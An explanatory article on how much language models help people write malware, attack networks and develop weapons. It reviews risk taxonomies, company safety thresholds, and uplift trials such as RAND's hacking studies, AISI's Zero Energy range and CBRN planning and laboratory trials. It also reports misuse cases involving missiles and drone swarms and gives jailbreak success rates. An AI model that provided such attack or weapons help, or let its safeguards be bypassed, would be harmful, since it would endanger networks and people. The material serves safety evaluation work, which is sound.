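# Language models assisting code generation for cyberattacks, weapons and other malicious use

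## What did the 2021 warning say, and how did it become a test of uplift?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Much of the text on the internet is source code, so the model can also write software, and a person can ask it for software that does damage. Researchers classify this danger as malicious use, meaning harm that somebody intends rather than harm caused by a model's mistakes. The category includes malware (software that breaks into, spies on or disables computers) and help with weapons. Companies now test for both before they release a major model. The tests are meant to measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which is a narrower question than the one researchers first raised.

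### The thirteenth risk

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) set out 21 risks in six groups. Its 23 authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and some also held university posts. The thirteenth risk, listed under malicious uses, was "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use".

Each entry opens with an invented exchange. In this one, a user asks for a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, to hack the computer systems of the authority that runs the Panama Canal. A note in brackets replaces the model's reply and describes it as working or nearly working code.

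In 2021, a person had to correct the code that models wrote and pick out the usable parts. The warning was that, as models grew, future tools might produce simple working programs with "less and less human curation". People could then use these tools to make malware or to help write the code inside harmful technologies "such as autonomous weapon systems", which select and attack targets without a human operator. The concern about weapons was therefore about their software, not about chatbots explaining how to culture a pathogen.

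Weidinger and colleagues marked every risk as either observed or anticipated. Observed risks had already appeared in language models; one was false information, which they called a well-documented problem in need of a remedy. Anticipated risks had not yet appeared, and further analysis would have to establish how likely they were and under what circumstances they mattered. All four malicious uses were marked as anticipated. The paper left out any risk that depended on abilities several years off, so Weidinger and colleagues evidently thought malicious code was within reach of the models they were considering or their near successors. They also cautioned, in a qualification that has held up well, that a language model alone might not be enough to cause such harms and that somebody might first have to build a purpose-made system around it.

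Weidinger and colleagues could cite only two pieces of evidence, and neither involved a model writing an attack. In one, researchers had used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to generate false reports of cyber threats, and expert analysts had believed them. Weidinger and colleagues presented this as a finding about disinformation, since fake reports could draw defenders away from real flaws. The other was a remark by OpenAI about its own coding model.

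### What OpenAI had found

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) described Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT that the company had trained further on public code, and a close relative of the system behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Part of the paper covered the model's hazards and included a warning about polymorphic malware. Antivirus programs recognise much malicious software by matching files against fingerprints of known samples, and polymorphic malware avoids a match by changing its own code while still doing the same job. Codex gives varying answers to the same request, which makes it easy to produce many different programs with the same function. Chen and colleagues reasoned from this that "a more capable code generation model could conceivably advance techniques" for making such malware.

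Weidinger and colleagues paraphrased this as a suggestion that such tools may lower the cost of polymorphic malware, but they left out the condition that the model would have to be more capable than Codex. The paraphrase is loose but not baseless, because Chen and colleagues called polymorphic malware a "possible exception" to their reassuring view of Codex itself in an appendix. Evidence from real attacks is needed to tell whether criminals have since made malware that rewrites itself with a model's help.

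The main finding was reassuring. Chen and colleagues judged that Codex models, at their 2021 level of capability, "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs and the short hostile inputs that attackers feed to databases and command lines. It could easily write code to encrypt every file in a directory, which has honest uses but could also be a component of malware. It was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanning tools, and the testers found no case in which it gave better or faster results. It offered no advantage over ordinary language models for writing the pretexts of phishing messages. The team also talked to professional threat analysts and monitored online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for automating code but no mention of using language models for malware.

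The 2021 Codex paper also considered whether a code model could write parts of complex safety-critical systems with offensive capabilities, which is close to the worry about weapons. It described this as unlikely because Codex could not design a whole system.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the tests were small and informal by later standards. Codex could produce harmful code in pieces, but Chen and colleagues also asked whether it was more efficient or effective than the conventional tools an attacker already had. They concluded that it was not. Most of the later testing relies on this comparison. They also expected the answer to change, and predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding the subtle flaws that rule-based scanners miss.

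### Weapons leave the list and come back

The DeepMind group published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at a conference the next year. It renamed the entry "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" and dropped the references to weapon systems and the Panama Canal, along with the argument about human curation. It kept the polymorphic malware and the fake threat reports. Weidinger and colleagues now defined anticipated risks as not yet observed but "sufficiently likely to merit attention", and they expected more of them to be observed over time. Disinformation had moved from anticipated to observed between the two versions, while malicious code was still classed as anticipated.

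The 2022 text was more definite about remedies. It described releasing access to models responsibly and monitoring how people use them as a key mitigation for malicious uses as a whole. That makes the company that controls access responsible for the mitigation. Companies took on this responsibility by writing safety frameworks built on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company says a model needs stronger protection.

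Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its framework to September 2023. It originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. These safeguards are refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm, and security against theft of the model. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary documents served as a foundation for the law.

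These frameworks split the single worry of 2021 into separate fields of testing, including one for cyberattacks and one for weapons. The weapons field is usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The split also changed the meaning of the worry, because a model can help with a chemical weapon without writing any code, for example by explaining how to obtain materials or why a preparation has failed.

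Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for weapons of this sort, both confined to chemistry and biology:

- **Known weapons.** A model crosses the first, CB-1 for short, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
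- **Novel weapons.** The second, CB-2, concerns models that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now standing in the way of new weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic pictures a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which with the model's help could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The harm it has in mind is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

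The same table has no row for cyberattacks. It also has none for the code of autonomous weapons, which Weidinger and colleagues originally named. The closest entry is a threshold for automated research, which lists weapons development among the fields where very fast progress could upset international security. Anthropic currently tests that threshold only on AI research.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for cyber. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI rated a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helped people with a basic technical background create a known threat. A model was "High" in cybersecurity if it removed bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set the threshold in both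 fields at enough assistance to add expected harm on a severe scale. That definition is based directly on consequences, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever estimates the harm.

Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its successor came out on 9 November 2026 in two forms, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, although the scaling policy's table sets no cyber threshold. Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Anthropic again placed the new model below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision.

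### What uplift measures

The word that ties these thresholds together is uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, define it as the increase in an adversary's capability "attributable to the AI model" over what other public tools make possible. In the simplest case, take a group of people and a task. Let *p*₁ be the share who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share of similar people who succeed without it. The uplift is the gap between the two, and there are two natural ways to state it:

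- as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points;
- as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, the number of times more likely success has become.

Absolute and relative increases in success can leave opposite impressions. Suppose 1% of novices complete some task with a search engine and 4% complete it with a model. The model has added three percentage points, which sounds negligible, but it has also made success four times as likely, which sounds alarming. A reader who sees only one of these figures will probably be misled. The table shows this case and two others, all with invented numbers.

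| Group | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 30 |
| Students | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |
| Experts | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 50 |

The novices have by far the largest ratio and the smallest difference. The expected increase in harm is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try and by the damage each success does, so three extra percentage points matter little for defaced websites but a great deal for an epidemic. The ratio becomes unstable as the baseline nears zero. If nobody succeeds without the model and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite.

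Rare successes are also hard to measure. If two groups of 50 novices have true success rates of 1% and 4%, there is a 60% chance that nobody in the first group succeeds and a 13% chance that nobody in the second does. By the usual statistical conventions, an experimenter would need about 420 people per group to detect this difference reliably. Small studies that found no significant uplift may therefore have missed a fourfold increase.

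Attacks and weapons projects also have many steps, so modest improvements at each step compound. If five independent steps each succeed half the time, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the project succeeds nearly 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. But if one step almost always fails and the model doesn't help with it, the project will almost always fail too, even if every other step succeeds.

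Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group is assumed to have. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs the internet and a conventional search engine. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 1% of people succeed with a search engine, 3% with a model from 2023 and 4% with the newest model. The newest model then adds three percentage points over the search engine but only one over the 2023 model. A company that always compared its newest model with the previous generation could report small increases indefinitely while the total kept growing. Using a baseline with a fixed date guards against this.

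Speed is worth comparing as well as success. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, parts of which Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours for a demanding research task. Graders estimated that the same submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, roughly a sevenfold saving, and 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished in the time without it. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the work was still poor despite the apparently large gain in speed. The time needed without the model is also an estimate, made by people who had just used the model or read its output and who may well misjudge how they or others would have managed alone.

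Uplift differs from what a model can do by itself. A model may write a flawless program but provide almost no uplift because any competent attacker could have downloaded the same thing. The file-encrypting code from Codex is arguably an example. A model may also fail every complete task in a test but still help a beginner by spotting the one error that had stopped them. Gupta and colleagues found the first kind of gap in their data. Some plans written with a model's help were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers could confirm a material gain over public tools in only one of the four CBRN fields.

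A model's own ability and the uplift it gives a novice converge as models need less supervision. Weidinger and colleagues were describing the model's own ability when they wrote of code that would require ever less human curation. If that trend continued until the person contributed only the request, a novice with the model would succeed about as often as the model alone. The novice's uplift would then be the model's success rate minus the novice's unaided success rate, which is usually close to zero for a serious cyberattack.

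## How much do language models add to an attacker's ability to break into computer systems?

In exercises in 2025, chatbots gave novices little measurable help in completing a whole attack. By April 2026, agents could finish the same exercises almost unaided. The change has at least two causes. The models had improved, and agents run commands and use tools themselves over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers.

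### What chatbots added in 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to study how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants had AI tools and half did not. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three attack chains, each an ordered series of steps from first access to an attacker's goal.

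Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. Their estimates of how much a model helped people complete whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

A gap is not significant when chance could fairly easily have produced one as large, but the true gap may still not be zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial had 39 novices in each group, and that 30% finished without a model and 48% with one. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. Those data would be compatible with no effect and with a doubling of successful attacks. An experimenter would need about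 110 novices in each group to detect an 18-point gap reliably.

The harder chains can put an upper bound on what people achieve with a model, even if nobody finishes them. If 78 people with a model all attempted a chain and none finished, the true completion rate would probably be below 4%. That bound would apply only to the people, models and time limit in the experiment. RAND gave participants eight hours and studied lower-skilled attackers, not experts.

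For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. One pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives. Several problems the interviewees described would make measured uplift too small. For example, members of the control group may secretly use AI, and participants new to chatbots may do much better after six months of practice. A company may also change a model during a study, as one interviewee noticed when the same model began refusing more requests. Measured uplift could also be too large, because participants know whether they have AI and may try harder if they do.

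In RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that the model helped novices most on the first questions, rather than equally at every step. An equal gain at every step would have compounded. They call the early help "onboarding" and suggest that the model supplied some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. That could still be dangerous if it brings more people into hacking, but it would not by itself make them good at it.

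Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with a model and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If the model helped some slower people finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the speedup.

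Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI access got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured models with at least some safeguards working. That is the right test of what the public could get, but it understates what the models could have contributed without safeguards.

A smaller experiment did find a significant effect, using a finer measure. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, studied "script kiddies", or low-skilled attackers. In its human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, each divided into steps. Those who had code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet. The 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the true gain could be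 much smaller or nearly twice as large.

The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each group were equally likely to lead on each task, the group with code would lead on at least seven about 3.5% of the time. But a second analysis, which combined the effects for each task, was not statistically significant. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen participant with code would outdo one without was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% means no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this method.

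The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. A person who reaches the third step of five instead of the second has made progress by Che and colleagues' measure, but has failed by a measure that counts only completed chains. Both sets of results are consistent with chatbots helping beginners get further, but usually not all the way to the end.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. On average, participants below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who happen to do badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help.

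IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a much larger comparison with the opposite result on who benefits. The company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams became more productive with agents, but less-skilled teams did worse. The teams were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is plausible for agents that often make mistakes, because noticing the mistakes takes expertise. The disadvantage should shrink as agents need less supervision.

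### The same challenges with agents

Four weeks after the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human supervisor had little to do except deal with processes that had hung.

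After this, a reader can no longer conclude from the trial that a novice with a public model would probably fail at a demanding attack. No one has shown the trial's figures to be wrong, but they cover only what people achieved in eight hours with the chatbots of 2025. RAND's second report changed both the models and the way they were used, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The re-test also didn't measure uplift directly, because it had no novices and no control group. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that rerunning an uplift study on a newer model means recruiting new participants, and RAND could move quickly because it used none. Estimating uplift from the re-test requires assuming that a novice would get roughly the same results from the agent as RAND's researchers did. If so, novices' success on the harder chains would rise from almost nothing to almost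 certain, which is close to the largest uplift possible. The assumption seems reasonable given how little expertise went into the prompts. Sperisen and colleagues name installing and running Claude Code as the remaining obstacle for non-technical users, and note that chatbots can help with that too.

Running commands makes so much difference because an agent gets the results directly and can try again without relying on the user. With a chatbot, the user has to run the suggested code, understand any error, describe it accurately and decide which advice to follow. A beginner can get lost at any of these steps, and a long attack repeats them many times. This would also explain why RAND's novices gained most at the start, where general explanations are useful, and less once they had to act on what they found.

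The harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. A company that tests its model with a poor harness may therefore conclude that the model is safer than it is. Booz Allen scored the models from network traffic and machine logs rather than from their own accounts of success, which makes the result more credible.

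In RAND's re-test, an agent found progress that a different model had already made on a target and built on it, saving time and money. At least one run therefore had a head start, which complicates the figures for speed and cost. Sperisen and colleagues treat the incident as a warning about real systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an intrusion.

### The Zero Energy range

RAND's exercises were Capture the Flag challenges, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a more demanding test, in which an agent has to explore a simulated network and link many steps together. AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weak route that the designers had planted. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of these ranges.

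AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, with automated protection on its machines. AISI wanted to see whether models could find and exploit a path through a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

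The models started with network access but no login credentials. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The medians below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
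|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The much-quoted time of five hours and 18 minutes comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Comparing the model with human attackers would require having people attempt the same range.

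Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true success rate of at least 74% on this network. This is strong evidence that the model can solve Zero Energy reliably, but because every run used the same network, it is much weaker evidence about companies in general.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. In 2021 Codex offered an attacker little beyond conventional tools, but an agent that invents its own approach to an unfamiliar network does part of a skilled attacker's job. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

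The caveats are substantial, and they do not all point in the same direction.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

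No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion. This is probably the most important gap, because the median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice something. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the skill that active defenders would test most severely, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model.

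A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They could reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines, so they effectively started with a foothold inside the company. The result is better evidence that a model can take over a network from inside than that it can break in from outside.

The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. To reach their goal, the models did not have to stay hidden, keep their access or do any damage.

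Other limits suggest that the runs understate what these models can do, and AISI describes the findings as a lower bound. It thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the runs alone are not enough to calculate this for either experts or novices. Experts might have broken into Zero Energy without the models, perhaps after weeks of work.

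AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good defensive practices, but its network was not fully hardened, because it had a configuration error and no one was monitoring it.

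### From exercises to real break-ins

Estimating harm from a model's test score requires several other estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm that results. The method starts with an estimate of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then uses evidence such as benchmark scores to infer how much AI raises each factor. The scores are most directly relevant to the chance of success, but even that estimate requires a judgment about how a test exercise compares with attacking a real company.

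Low cost could matter more by making attacks more numerous and frequent. Suppose an agent costs $168 per attempt and breaks into only one real network in a hundred. Each break-in would then cost about $17,000 in computing on average and take hardly any of a skilled person's time. A criminal who does not care which company is the victim could accept that 99% failure rate, even though it would look reassuring in a laboratory test.

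Tests also stop being informative once models pass them all. Sperisen and colleagues think Capture the Flag challenges are close to that point. The Astra models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

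Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can detect and counter attacks. They also note that tests of offence alone don't measure how AI helps the defence. Such exercises are much more expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI plans a smaller change for the next version of Zero Energy. It will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside, which should show how much the configuration error helped.

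## How much do language models help someone make a weapon?

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned that language models could help people write malicious code, including software for autonomous weapons. Researchers have measured the part about weapon software least. Anthropic has caught several groups using its models to write such software, but no public study seems to have compared similar people writing it with and without a model. Nearly all the controlled studies concern CBRN weapons, especially biological ones, where a person may know what to do and still be unable to do it.

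### Software for missiles and drones

Most of the documented cases come from a single report by Anthropic (2026) on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports six cases of conventional weapons development: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic described this as a new kind of abuse, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

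In the Yemeni case, a group in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and another set of missiles. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the group used the company's programming agent "in place of human software engineers" to write the software that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle. The group ran several copies of the agent at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

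The group evidently found the model useful, and if it could not have hired engineers, the model may have helped it a lot. The failed test doesn't show how much the model helped, since a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software. The group wanted its ballistic missile to have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres but had not achieved this.

One of the Russian cases is closer to the 2021 warning. Freelancers used Claude while working on a swarm of kamikaze drones. *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*, from Tom's Hardware, describes target selection and detonation "without a human in the loop".

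Anthropic has also tested how well models write such code on their own. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the test, in which a simulated drone has to reach a vehicle on a road. The model writes the flight software, launches the drone, receives the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, and revises the code before the next launch. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings. The table shows the share of launches that hit the target.

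| Simulated target | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked and easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Every model failed almost completely against camouflage, evasive driving and decoys. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did poorly here but better than Sonnet 5. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw it.

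Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Launches within a trial share much of the same code, so 60 launches from five trials provide less information than 60 independent attempts. The test also had no human participants, so it measured what a model can do rather than how much it helps people. Anthropic notes that some Ukrainian drones already fly the last few hundred metres to a target by themselves. A state that has such drones would mainly save labour by using a model, while a small group without engineers might gain a capability it could not otherwise have.

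Models have also helped people produce software in two demonstrations outside the weapons field. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had models write all the code for a drone control station and then used it with a real drone in flight. Burke is an electrical engineer, so this is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published a case study in which chatbots helped non-technical members of the armed forces produce workable software unrelated to weapons. It is reasonable to expect that models help with weapon software about as much as they help with other software of the same difficulty, but nobody has published a measurement of this. A group building a weapon would still need materials, manufacturing equipment and real test flights.

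### Attack plans on paper

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a CBRN weapon, so most early studies, several of which Gupta and colleagues summarise, asked them to write a plan and had experts grade it. In 2024 RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (*p* = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). With only 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023.

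In Anthropic's 2025 trial, by contrast, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on their plans, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each condition had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually good planners could have changed the ratios a great deal. A plan that scores 2.53 times as high also isn't necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work.

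Gupta and colleagues' own study for Amazon, from July 2026, is much larger. It covered all four CBRN fields, with 527 teams of non-experts and 67 expert graders. They tested an unnamed "pre-release frontier model".

In each field, one group planned with a conventional search engine and a second planned with the model from the start. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped with writing plans by comparing those written from scratch with and without it, and how much it helped with revising plans by comparing the third group's plans before and after revision. Technical and operational experts graded every plan without knowing whether its writers had used the model.

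Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. Only the radiological plans showed such a gain. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their science. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material gain.

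One weakness of the design is that no group revised its plans without the model. The third group had four extra hours as well as the model, and people often improve a plan simply by returning to it. Extra time alone could not have produced the radiological result, because the strict rule also required the model to help with plans written from scratch. But a real gain could have appeared in only one of the comparisons, so failing to meet the rule does not prove that there was no uplift.

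Amazon then trained the model not to give the radiological help and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. The published uplift therefore applies to the model before these changes, not the version customers received. It is also based on experts' estimates of whether the plans would work, because nobody carried them out.

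### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Graders can miss the difficulty of carrying out a plan. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to measure this, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done such work. All ten tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and half of them had access to OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. An earlier version of the chatbot repeatedly told volunteers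 to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

The main evidence is a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The model group used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

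The five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the steps and which supplies to request. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. It was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

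Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), even though the test was one-sided (only a gain from models was tested for) and so easier to pass than a two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

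Nine successes are too few to tell whether models help people complete the whole sequence. Two more in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The 95% interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% rate by those figures gives a range of about 1.6% to 17% for the true success rate with models. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people per group.

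Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If such gains compounded over three independent tasks, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. But their estimate for the core sequence from the same statistical model was only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial provides no evidence of compounding.

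The people with models did get further. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the group with models completed the step more often than the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern appeared in all the tasks the researchers analysed this way, and it resembles the result of RAND's hacking trial, in which chatbots helped novices start more than they helped them finish.

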